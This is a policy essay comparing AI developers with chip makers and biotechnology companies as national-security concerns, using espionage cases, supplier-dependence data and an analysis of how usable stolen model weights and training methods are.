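# Could AI Developers Become a Larger National-Security Concern than Chip Makers and Biotechnology Companies?

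## What did experts predict in 2024?

*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, published by the American news outlet Axios on 19 March 2024, included a prediction that spies would come to care more about AI developers than about chip makers or biotechnology companies. The prediction covered only espionage, which is narrower than the question of whether AI developers are the larger security concern overall. All three industries are made up of private businesses whose technology governments treat as a matter of national security. Advanced chips run missiles as well as data centres, and engineered microbes are used to make medicines and could be used to make weapons. General-purpose AI models are the newest of these technologies, and the companies that train them are young and growing fast.

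### The companies and what they hold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. This would include a supermarket that adapts a chatbot for its customers. The comparison with chip makers only makes sense for the much smaller group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek.

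Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until its answers are good enough. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored as files, and someone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training. The chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics.

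"Chip maker" covers several kinds of company. Designers such as Nvidia draw up the circuits, and those without their own factories are called "fabless". Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC run the factories, known as fabs, that make the chips, and companies such as ASML in the Netherlands build the machines inside the fabs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that the world had 94 advanced fabs at the end of 2015, including 17 in the United States and 71 in Asia. The WTO puts fabless firms' revenue at $153 billion in 2020, about a third of the industry's total, up from 7.6% in 2000. It also finds that about 80% of the world's capacity for making wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, is in Taiwan, South Korea, China, Japan and Singapore.

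Bengio and colleagues define biotechnology as the use of biological processes to develop products and services. Biotechnology companies engineer, sequence or manufacture biological material. They include drug makers and the contractors that sequence DNA or grow cells for them.

The Axios article was mostly about insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, intentionally or not. The definition covers someone who mistypes an e-mail address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. Espionage fits best under what CISA calls a collusive threat, in which an insider works with somebody outside. It fits less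 well with CISA's account of malicious insiders, because the agency gives their motives as personal gain or a grievance, and neither describes an engineer whose home government is pressing him to spy. Axios was concerned with such engineers and with spies who take jobs under false pretences. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, adding material on AI and remote work.

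### The prediction and the people around it

According to Axios, experts predicted that AI developers "could become even bigger targets" than chip manufacturers and biotechnology companies. Codebook, the cybersecurity newsletter that Axios (2024) sent out on the same day, has the same sentence with "will" instead of "could". Only "will" commits the forecaster to a result, since a prediction that something "could" happen is almost impossible to get wrong. Axios later corrected one interviewee's former job title in the web version, though not in the newsletter. The correction notice covers only the job title, so it is unclear whether "could" was also a later change. Neither version includes a date by which the prediction should come true or a measure of "bigger".

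Neither version attributes the sentence to a named person. Axios cited four people on espionage and insiders, plus Matt Keating of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, who listed other dangers such as malware and the poisoning of training data. In the remarks Axios published, none of the five ranks AI developers above chip makers and biotechnology companies as a target. Unnamed interviewees may have done so, or the reporter may have condensed what the named ones said into a stronger claim.

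Gregory Allen came closest to a forecast, telling Axios he suspected that the next five years for AI would look like the past five in the semiconductor industry. Allen is a former policy official at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Six months before the article, he had testified to a Senate subcommittee as head of an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (Allen 2023, *Advanced Technology*). Five years from March 2024 is March 2029, so a little over half of the period had passed by October 2026.

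Allen compared AI's future with the chip industry's past, so his forecast will be right if AI developers suffer as much spying by 2029 as chip companies did between 2019 and 2024. Even then, AI developers could still not be a larger concern than chip makers, because chip companies may also be suffering more spying by that time. Allen gave no figures for the earlier period, so judging his forecast will require some agreement on how much spying chip companies suffered in those years. He also said that some organisations do not take the problem seriously, and that hackers still get into the ones that do.

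Andrew Grotto, a White House cyber official under Obama and Trump, gave a reason to go further than Allen. He said a thief with a chip manufacturer's secrets still needs other resources to build the hardware, whereas AI is code that a thief can quickly put to new use. This bears on whom spies will target, because it affects how much a theft is worth to them. But Grotto's remarks, as Axios reported them, compare AI only with chips. Axios itself added that stolen AI secrets are also quicker to use than stolen biotechnology secrets, and no expert named in the article defends that half of the prediction.

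John Carlin, a former Justice Department official and a partner at the law firm Paul Weiss, discussed how easily spies could succeed. He had given talks to smaller AI companies and advised some of them. In some of those cases, he said, the companies had not thought about insider threats at all, and investors were pressing them to launch products quickly. Larger developers such as Google and Microsoft, by contrast, had run counter-espionage programmes for years. Carlin recommended inexpensive steps: listing the company's proprietary data, finding out who has access to it, and asking the regional FBI office for a briefing. His evidence was his own experience with an unstated number of clients and audiences, and he limited his claim to "some" of them. Paul Weiss's own notice about the article omitted the "some" and described him as speaking about smaller AI companies in general.

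Brandon Pugh, then policy director for cybersecurity and emerging threats at the R Street Institute, another think tank, was more pessimistic about remedies. He said insider theft is hard to catch without a camera on every employee or a check at every exit, and that no perfect solution exists. That is probably true, but it applies equally to vaccine plants and chip fabs, so it doesn't help rank AI developers against them.

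Axios also argued that American AI companies faced more of the pressure from spies because the United States had little foreign competition in AI in March 2024, whereas spies who want chip secrets can target leading companies in several parts of the world. This is a decent reason to expect a lot of spying on each leading AI developer, but a weaker reason to think the AI industry as a whole attracts more spying than the chip industry. It also holds only as long as the American lead does. The only espionage case in the article is the indictment that month of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. One indictment and a handful of interviews were enough to show that the danger was real in 2024, but not that it was about to exceed the danger to chip makers and biotechnology companies.

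### Targets, sources of harm and suppliers

In a bank robbery, the bank is the target and the robber is the threat. The sensible response to a run of robberies is to build better vaults, not to treat banks as dangerous. The US Department of Homeland Security makes the same distinction in its official risk vocabulary, which defines a target as an asset, network, system or area that an adversary chooses to attack, and a threat as a person, entity, action or event that has, or indicates, the potential to do harm (DHS 2010).

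The claim that AI developers are a larger security concern than chip makers or biotechnology companies can mean three things. They could be a bigger *target*, a bigger *source of harm* if they act recklessly, or a bigger *supplier risk* if they can cut off customers who have no alternative. A company may rank high on one of these and low on another, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

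**Target.** Here the question is what adversaries want to steal, infiltrate or sabotage. The 2024 prediction belongs under this heading, and even here "bigger" is ambiguous. DHS splits the likelihood of a successful attack into two quantities and multiplies them:

likelihood of a successful attack = likelihood of an attempt × likelihood that an attempt succeeds

In this scheme, the number of attempted thefts stands for threat and the share that succeed stands for vulnerability. Suppose spies attempt ten thefts a year from chip manufacturers and one succeeds, while they attempt five from AI start-ups and two succeed. In this invented example, the chip manufacturers are the bigger target, but the start-ups lose more secrets. Allen's forecast is partly about attempts, and Carlin's and Pugh's remarks are about success. Grotto's point concerns the value of the secrets, which neither quantity measures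 directly but which gives spies a motive to try. The world has thousands of biotechnology companies and only a few leading AI developers, so biotechnology could attract more attempts in total while each AI developer attracts more than any single biotechnology company.

The best evidence would be a count of attempted thefts in each industry over the same years, with the value of what was taken, but such a count probably doesn't exist. Companies fear for their reputations and in most places don't have to report an insider. Many attempts also look like ordinary business. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes Chinese state-owned enterprises that used consulting firms or company branches in the United States to hire people who held trade secrets and eventually passed them on. Prosecutions are easier to count, but they come late, which makes a young industry look safer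 than it is. The indictment of Ding, in March 2024, dates his first uploads of Google's files to May 2022.

Evidence about intent can fill part of the gap. The Chinese government has published its technological ambitions for decades. ITIF traces them from the 863 Program of 1986, which covered supercomputing, to Made in China 2025, which named ten high-value sectors. Defenders can use such lists to identify the sectors the government wants, but the lists don't rank them.

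Attacks on AI developers could also rise above those on chip manufacturers even if the developers' secrets are no more valuable. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their plans when they meet an obstacle, for instance by moving to a less protected victim. If chip manufacturers have spent years improving their security and AI start-ups have not, some spies may turn to the start-ups simply because they are easier to steal from.

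A company could be a national-security concern as a **source of harm**, meaning that its own products injure the country through misuse, an accident or loss of control. This can happen without theft or any ill intent at the company. The evidence should include a record of incidents, tests of what the products can do, an estimate of how bad the worst plausible outcome is, and a comparison with what people could do anyway. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for how much releasing a model raises the danger above the level that existing models and other technologies have already created. A model that only repeats what is in every university library adds little risk. Uplift studies measure the difference by comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have, say, only an internet connection.

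This evidence is thin for AI. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks, and that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. Anyone who ranks AI developers first as a source of harm is therefore relying on tests, individual incidents and judgement about where the technology is going. That may be reasonable, since a full record of disasters would exist only after they had happened. But the ranking is less certain than one based on long records of accidents.

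A state that relies on a company faces supplier risk, because the company could fail, restrict its service or answer to a hostile government. Contracts, ownership and law show which government work runs on the product, who can order the company to do what, and how long a replacement would take. Having an alternative that keeps things working when one supplier drops out greatly lowers the risk. Chip manufacturers are hard to replace because about four-fifths of wafer capacity is in five Asian economies and a new fab takes years to build, so a country that loses access cannot simply order elsewhere. An AI developer would have to be very hard to replace to rank above them on dependence alone. It could still rank above them on control if it can change or withdraw a service that an army is already using, or if a foreign government can make it do so.

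Governments also respond to each kind of concern differently. They help targets protect themselves, limit sources of harm, and exclude risky suppliers or look for alternatives to them. An official who confuses these concerns may punish a company because spies target it, or guard the secrets of a company whose product is the problem. Theft can also turn one concern into another. A developer that keeps a dangerous model behind safeguards is a target, but once a thief runs a copy without those safeguards, the model becomes a source of harm.

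## Why compare AI developers with chip makers and biotechnology companies?

American counterintelligence officials grouped the three industries together more than two years before the 2024 prediction. In October 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US government office that leads the defence against foreign spies, narrowed its protection of advanced technology to five sectors: artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems (Axios, 2021). The center began warning companies and researchers in these fields that the Chinese and Russian governments were trying to obtain their work by both legal and illegal means.

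In an interview for Marketplace's *U.S. officials warn tech companies of foreign threats in five key areas* (2021), Michael Orlando of the center said the five technologies would be transformative and might determine whether the United States remains the world's leading superpower. He was describing how much the country stands to lose, not how often spies try to steal from each sector, and he didn't rank the five. The list is therefore a good reason to treat AI, chips and biotechnology as comparable, but it doesn't show which is the bigger target.

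US policymakers still group these industries together. On 22 October 2026, the US Treasury proposed new limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology. The proposal would add biotechnology to semiconductors, AI and quantum computing on the list of technologies for which deals with China get extra scrutiny, according to Owens and Bettelheim (2026) in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*.

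Calling AI developers a larger concern also requires a baseline. Chip makers and biotechnology companies are a practical choice because they have a much longer record as security concerns than AI developers do. Courts have tried people for stealing chip secrets, and governments have worked to reduce their dependence on foreign chip and drug suppliers.

### The chip production chain

Nvidia's engineers produce a set of computer files that lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. TSMC then builds the circuit on a wafer, layer by layer. One machine lays down a thin film. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and measuring equipment checks the result. TSMC repeats this cycle many times before the wafer is cut up and the chips are packaged. Every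 step has its own gases, temperatures and timings, and the full set of settings is the process recipe. A company with the right machines but no recipe would have to find one by trial and error, ruining many wafers in the process.

Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength lets a machine draw narrower lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV lithography machines. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) says that American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from reaching the frontier of chip manufacturing at scale. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Washington think tank Hudson Institute, was asking a Senate committee for stricter export controls, so he had a reason to stress that the existing ones work. But he also reports that Chinese companies still buy enormous volumes of chipmaking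 equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Evidently, these other machines have not made up for the lack of EUV.

TSMC began mass-producing its 2-nanometre generation of processors in late 2025, and ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026) describes them as the most advanced in the world. The number is a label for the generation rather than a measurement, and smaller numbers are newer. AI chips also need very fast memory, which manufacturers make by stacking dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's ordinary working memory. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for AI memory, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*.

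A chip that Nvidia designs in California may depend on a lithography machine from ASML in the Netherlands, a TSMC chip factory in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. These companies can't replace one another because each makes a different product.

China's experience gives some idea of how hard they are to replace. Feith says Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its strongest Chinese competitor. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1% to 2% of the US total of about 6.9 million. But the gap reflects export controls as well as the difficulty of the work, so a friendly country with money and free access to the machines would presumably catch up faster than China has.

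A country can also get around a ban on buying chips by smuggling them. Feith cites estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of about 660,000 would be a third of all the computing power in the country. But smuggled chips don't give China the ability to make the next generation, and a supply that depends on smugglers is hardly secure.

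### Who has stolen chip secrets?

Feith's testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, named TSMC, ASML and American chip companies as counterintelligence targets. He argued that China will go after the staff and know-how behind any technology it cannot buy. Cases from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan support his emphasis on people. Most involve employees who changed jobs, though the buyer was not always Chinese.

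The American memory maker Micron sued Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, in 2017. According to Blocks and Files, Micron alleged that Fujian Jinhua was using illegally obtained DRAM manufacturing secrets. In September 2018 a federal grand jury indicted Fujian Jinhua, the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC and three individuals on what the Justice Department described as charges of conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets for Fujian Jinhua's benefit. Prosecutors said Fujian Jinhua had worked with UMC engineers who used to work at Micron. The engineers never appeared in an American court because Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

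UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, accepted a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecutors in their case against Fujian Jinhua. In exchange, prosecutors dropped the charges of economic espionage and conspiracy against UMC. Jeffrey Rosen, then the US deputy attorney general, said UMC had stolen the secrets so that China could become self-sufficient in computer memory without spending its own time or money.

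Judge Maxine Chesney, however, found Fujian Jinhua not guilty at trial because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC's plea leaves no doubt that a theft took place, but the government couldn't prove the case against the Chinese state company that would have made the theft espionage for a foreign state.

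According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*, an engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied Samsung's secret process recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM by hand onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016 and smuggled them out of the company. Software that watches for unusual downloads would not have detected this. The case fits Brandon Pugh's remark to Axios in 2024 that insider theft is hard to catch without a camera on every employee.

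The recipe ended up at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that had hired several people from Samsung. One of them, Jeon, managed CXMT's equipment investment and received about 2.9 billion won ($2 million) from the company over six years. A Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026. An appeal court reduced the sentence to five years in October, partly because Jeon had not worked directly on chip development and had testified in another CXMT case. Kim, who headed the first phase of development at CXMT, received six years and four months in April after South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a retrial. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years. Park is still the subject of an Interpol notice, and other former Samsung employees are on trial.

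Jeon also said in a written statement that CXMT's chief executive at the time summoned Korean employees in late 2016, demanded Samsung's recipes and equipment information, and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. This account warrants some caution because Jeon had denied everything at the first trial and was now asking for a shorter sentence.

South Korean authorities said the theft helped make it possible for China to develop the stacked memory that AI chips use, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). If they are right, 12 pages of notes helped a new competitor get started in a market that three companies dominate. But CXMT also needed machines, factories and experienced staff, and it is hard to separate what the notes contributed from what the former Samsung employees already knew.

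Of these cases, the one over TSMC's 2-nanometre technology led to the longest sentence. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC* reports that he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential material between 2023 and 2025. They gave him information that included secrets about the etching equipment for 2-nanometre chips. TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025.

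In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence. The court fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary 150 million New Taiwan dollars ($4.8 million), of which 100 million goes to TSMC. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, who had received six years, and made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) and CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026).

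The court found that Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids as a supplier, and the judge said Chen's main motive was to improve his own performance at work, according to AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). The case did not involve spying for China. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any involvement by the company as an organisation.

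Taiwan still treated the theft as a security offence. According to ABC Color, prosecutors called it the first case about "national core technology" under the National Security Act, which has covered chip processes more advanced than 14 nanometres since 2022. The heavy sentence is therefore much better evidence of how highly Taiwan values the technology than of how hard its adversaries are trying to get it.

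A newer TSMC case is closer to ordinary espionage. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. The prosecutors say the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network with links to the Chinese military. No court has yet made findings in this case as detailed as those about Chen.

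**SK Hynix.** In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of South Korea's other large memory maker. The employee had leaked image-sensor technology to Chinese companies while applying for jobs, including at Huawei's chip unit, according to Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*. Police arrested another former employee, who was suspected of taking more than 3,000 pages on the equipment that deposits extremely thin layers of material on a chip and had joined Huawei in the same month as leaving SK Hynix, according to SentinelOne's *Chips and Spies*. *Chips and Spies* also describes a surge in insider theft from the semiconductor industry. SentinelOne sells security products, and it lists cases rather than counting them over time, so the surge may be real, but the list alone doesn't establish it.

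Ten years passed between Park's 12 pages and the appeal court's decision on Jeon, so a theft can take years to appear in court records. TSMC's case took barely a year from the company's report to the final sentences, because the company caught the theft while the people involved were still within reach of Taiwanese police.

### Can a chip maker itself be the danger?

The US government suspected Fujian Jinhua of theft and also considered it a threat to national security. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company on national-security grounds more than five years before Judge Chesney acquitted it, the South China Morning Post reports. Officials can blacklist a company in this way because of what it might do or whom it might serve, without the proof that a criminal court requires.

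Micron was the victim in the American case, but the Chinese government has restricted the company's business in China, a move the South China Morning Post called an escalation of the tech war. One government can thus see a company as a target while another sees it as a supplier risk. An American AI developer should expect the same treatment abroad, regardless of how the US government views it.

Feith wants the Commerce Department to blacklist more companies, including SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography machines, and dozens of factories that reportedly produce restricted chips for Huawei. He worries that they will help China build up its own chip industry. This idea of danger is very broad, since it covers companies in a rival country simply for being good at their work.

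### Biotechnology as a target

The best-known attempts to steal biotechnology secrets came during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused APT29, a hacking group they tied to Russian intelligence, of targeting organisations developing vaccines. Five days later the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers and said they had looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines, tests and treatments.

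These were accusations of attempted theft during an emergency, when every government wanted the same product. They show that a biotechnology company can become a top target very quickly, and that its importance may fade when the emergency ends. A chip manufacturer's secrets stay valuable for as long as the industry uses the manufacturing process they describe.

Feith sees a related problem with start-ups, including biotechnology companies. A start-up can go from unimportant to essential within months, and the American government has no systematic way of noticing. He argues that China looks for such companies through investors, research partnerships, recruitment and hacking. However, he gives no biotechnology example, and most of his examples of already important companies are AI developers and chip makers.

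### Genetic data and Chinese suppliers

Most American concern about biotechnology is now about Chinese companies that Americans use, rather than Chinese theft from American companies. The most prominent example involving data is BGI, a large Chinese DNA-sequencing company. Hospitals, researchers and drug makers send sequencing companies samples to turn into files of genetic code, so these companies get the data without having to steal it. Members of Congress worried that China could gain access to sensitive human and genomic data in this way and use it to advance its biotechnology industry, according to Mondaq's *WuXi AppTec Added To DOW's 1260H List*.

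The concern is plausible because large collections of genomes are valuable for developing drugs, and people cannot change their DNA after a leak as they can a password. But the concern is about what could happen, so it doesn't require proof that BGI has given American patients' data to the Chinese government, and it shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the evidence of theft in the Samsung case.

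The US government has acted on the concern anyway. The June 2026 edition of the Department of War's list of "Chinese military companies" includes BGI Group and seven of its affiliates, as well as MGI and Novogene, according to Mondaq's *National Security Controls And The Life Sciences Sector*.

One concern about WuXi AppTec is that American companies depend on it. The contractor helps other companies discover, test, develop and manufacture drugs, and it earned about 65% of its 2023 revenue from American customers, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). In a 2024 survey of 124 companies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese or Chinese-controlled manufacturer. More than two-thirds of respondents were small companies, which usually have no factories of their own.

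Switching contractors can take years. In the same survey, 52% of the companies said that moving production of a drug already on sale could take two to eight years, because a new site has to copy the process, run tests and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, has said American companies would need at least eight years to develop alternatives to WuXi AppTec's services. In its main report, published in April 2025, the commission warned that the United States was falling behind China in key areas of biotechnology and urged Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years.

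The eight-year figure is probably too high as a general rule. It comes from the companies' own estimates, and companies that benefit from a cheap contractor have an interest in saying they can't do without it. Some of them moved much faster when they had to. After the Department of War put WuXi AppTec on its list on 8 June 2026, customers cancelled contracts and moved programmes to its competitors within weeks, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. These may have been the easiest programmes to move, since a laboratory test is easier to transfer to another contractor than an approved production line.

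The department justified the listing in one sentence, which alleged indirect Chinese state ownership and indirect links to the military. WuXi AppTec denied this and sued three days later. On 7 August a federal court suspended the listing after finding the evidence deficient. The department had relied on a "5.32% stake" held by a fund of a Chinese state aviation company, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec. The fund owned closer to 0.001% of the company.

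The department took WuXi AppTec off the list in November, though it may put the company back on other grounds and the lawsuit continues. The removal weakens the claim that the Chinese military has influence over WuXi AppTec, but American drug companies are just as dependent on the company as before. Depending on a supplier is risky even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, because a Chinese export ban or a war over Taiwan could also cut off its services.

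### The BIOSECURE Act

Congress tried to deal with both the data and the dependence through the BIOSECURE Act. Early versions of the bill named Chinese companies, including BGI and WuXi AppTec. The House passed one such version in September 2024, but it did not become law. In the summer of 2025, supporters brought the bill back as an amendment to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (McMillin, 2026, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States*). Congress then removed the names and let officials decide which companies the law would cover. President Trump signed the result on 18 December 2025 as section 851 of the defence act.

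The law restricts federal spending. Once it takes effect, agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", contract with anyone who uses them to carry out the contract, or fund their use through grants or loans. An American drug maker with no federal contracts or funding can therefore keep its Chinese contractor. The law also does not affect Medicare Part B or Medicaid, so the government can keep paying for patients' medicines under those programmes.

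The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, must publish the first list of companies of concern by 18 December 2026. It had not done so by 26 November, when Legal 500 reported that the list was on schedule. A company can qualify by being on the Department of War's list or through a separate finding by the budget office, so WuXi AppTec could still be included despite the court's decision.

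If agencies use all the time the law allows, the first bans will start in mid to late 2028, and existing arrangements will be protected until about 2033. That is eight years after the president signed the law, and the commission estimated that replacing WuXi AppTec would also take eight years. The delay gives companies time to change suppliers, but China could exploit their dependence in the meantime.

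American drug companies are also becoming dependent on China because they increasingly license drugs that Chinese companies invented. Such deals reached about $136 billion in 2025. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would ban covered American investments in Chinese biotechnology but not licensing deals (Liu, 2026, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal as a step towards medicines that Americans research, develop and make at home (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*). A separate bill before Congress would extend the screening to licences. Until something like it passes, the investment ban would leave much of this dependence in place.

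### How the two industries fit the three readings

Chip makers are mainly targets and supplier risks. Both a Chinese competitor and an employee of a Japanese supplier have sought their secrets, and a country that lost access to TSMC or ASML would have no comparable company to turn to. Chip makers rank low as sources of harm because a chip does nothing until somebody runs a program on it. A hardware maker could still keep the ability to switch off its products remotely. According to Feith, the Chinese company Deye disabled power inverters abroad during a commercial dispute in 2024. However, inverters are not advanced chips, and the danger in that case comes from a customer's reliance on the supplier, so it is a supplier risk.

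Biotechnology companies can be targets, supplier risks and sources of harm. Vaccine developers were targets in 2020. WuXi AppTec is a supplier risk because it is hard to replace, and BGI is one because it holds data that a foreign government might want. Biotechnology can also be a source of harm in a way that chipmaking can't, because the skills used to engineer a useful microbe could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen.

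AI developers therefore have to exceed a different standard on each reading. They could pass chip makers as a source of harm quite easily, but would then have to be compared with engineered pathogens. Dependence is the hardest test, because a customer would have to find an AI model about as difficult to replace as a TSMC factory or an approved drug production line. On theft, courts have been handling cases from the chip industry for much longer, and a fair comparison has to consider both how many thieves prosecutors have caught and how quickly a thief could put a stolen model to use.

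## Is a stolen AI model easier to use than a stolen chip design?

A count of thefts doesn't measure how much each one helps the thief. Andrew Grotto told Axios that chip secrets are useless without other resources, whereas a thief can repurpose AI innovations "pretty rapidly". He is mostly right about chips. But an AI developer holds both the weights of finished models and the methods for training new ones, and a thief can use the weights much sooner.

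### What a chip thief still needs

A chip designer's layout files are a very detailed drawing, so a thief who steals them still needs a factory to make the chip. Engineers draw a layout to fit one manufacturer's process, so a layout made for TSMC's factories won't work in another company's without a lot of redesign, and the thief couldn't realistically ask TSMC to make the chip. Even a legitimate customer waits months after handing over the files to get the first chips. A thief who has to adapt the design to a less advanced factory would probably need a year or more, and would end up with a worse chip.

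Engineers tune a chipmaking process recipe to particular machines, so a thief needs similar machines to use it, and governments can withhold them. A manufacturer that already has such machines might benefit from a stolen recipe within months, but one that has to build a factory first would need years.

Recipes also leave out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people haven't written down and often couldn't. A novice can follow a bread recipe exactly and still bake a dense loaf, because people can't learn from a recipe how the dough should feel. Similarly, an engineer who has run the same etching machine for years may be able to tell from a slight change in the test wafers which part is wearing out. This is probably one reason why companies that want chip secrets, such as CXMT, hire people as well as collect documents.

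Still, a thief who already has the "additional resources" in Grotto's argument can use some chip secrets quickly. Tokyo Electron already made chipmaking machines, so TSMC's etching secrets could have improved its next bid almost immediately.

### Sequences, cell lines and drug factories

Axios seems right to extend the argument to biotechnology for most medicines, although the information can be very easy to carry. The gene for a protein drug may be only a few thousand letters long, far smaller than any leading AI model, and companies often publish such sequences in their patents. A laboratory can turn the sequence into DNA within weeks. It is harder to get living cells to produce large amounts of the protein at the same purity in every batch.

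A cell line solves part of that problem. It is a population of cells, descended from one engineered cell, that keeps dividing and making the same product, so one frozen vial is enough to start with. But the cells' output depends on nutrients, temperature and oxygen. Purifying the product takes many more steps, and much of the skill involved is hard to write down.

Legitimate transfers give some idea of how long this takes. The companies that expected to need two to eight years to change manufacturers would be moving their own products openly. Some of that time is for regulatory approval, which a government could shorten in an emergency, so a state that stole a vaccine process might take less time. But it would still need a factory and people who know how to run it.

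### Finished models and training methods

Someone with a model's stolen weights needs much less to use them than someone with a stolen chip design. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists only compute and the model's architecture (the structure that determines how the weights fit together) as other requirements for running a stolen model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Recreating the weights would require the training data, the developer's algorithms and far more compute.

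The thief also needs little of the developer's tacit knowledge. Training a leading model requires judgement about which data to include and what to do when a run goes wrong, but the stolen file already contains the results of that judgement. Setting up the software to run a very large model also takes skill, but engineers outside the leading developers have plenty of practice with models that anyone can download. A competent team could probably have a stolen model working within days or weeks.

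Stolen weights are a finished product, like a smuggled chip and unlike a stolen chip design. But a thief can copy the weights as often as he likes, while smugglers have to move every chip physically. The developer also keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft.

Training methods are closer to a process recipe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, examines "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

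This makes some methods more valuable than any single model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but only to a thief with enough compute, data and engineers to apply them. A thief without these could sell the methods to someone better equipped. Grotto's word "innovations" fits methods better than weights, so his argument, as worded, is about methods, which take longer to use.

A stolen AI training method is still easier to use than a stolen chip recipe, because compute is easier to rent than a fab. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the institute's director, Colin Kahl, mentioned reports of Chinese developers training models remotely in data centres in places like Malaysia. A thief with a training method could rent chips and finish a run in months. It would be much harder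 to rent an advanced fab and have its owner install a competitor's stolen process.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each of them in two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. There are eight bits in a byte, so over a line that carries one gigabit per second:

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

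One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. At two bytes per parameter, it would take about 12.4 hours to copy. Storing each parameter less precisely, in one byte or half a byte, shrinks the file and the copying time in proportion.

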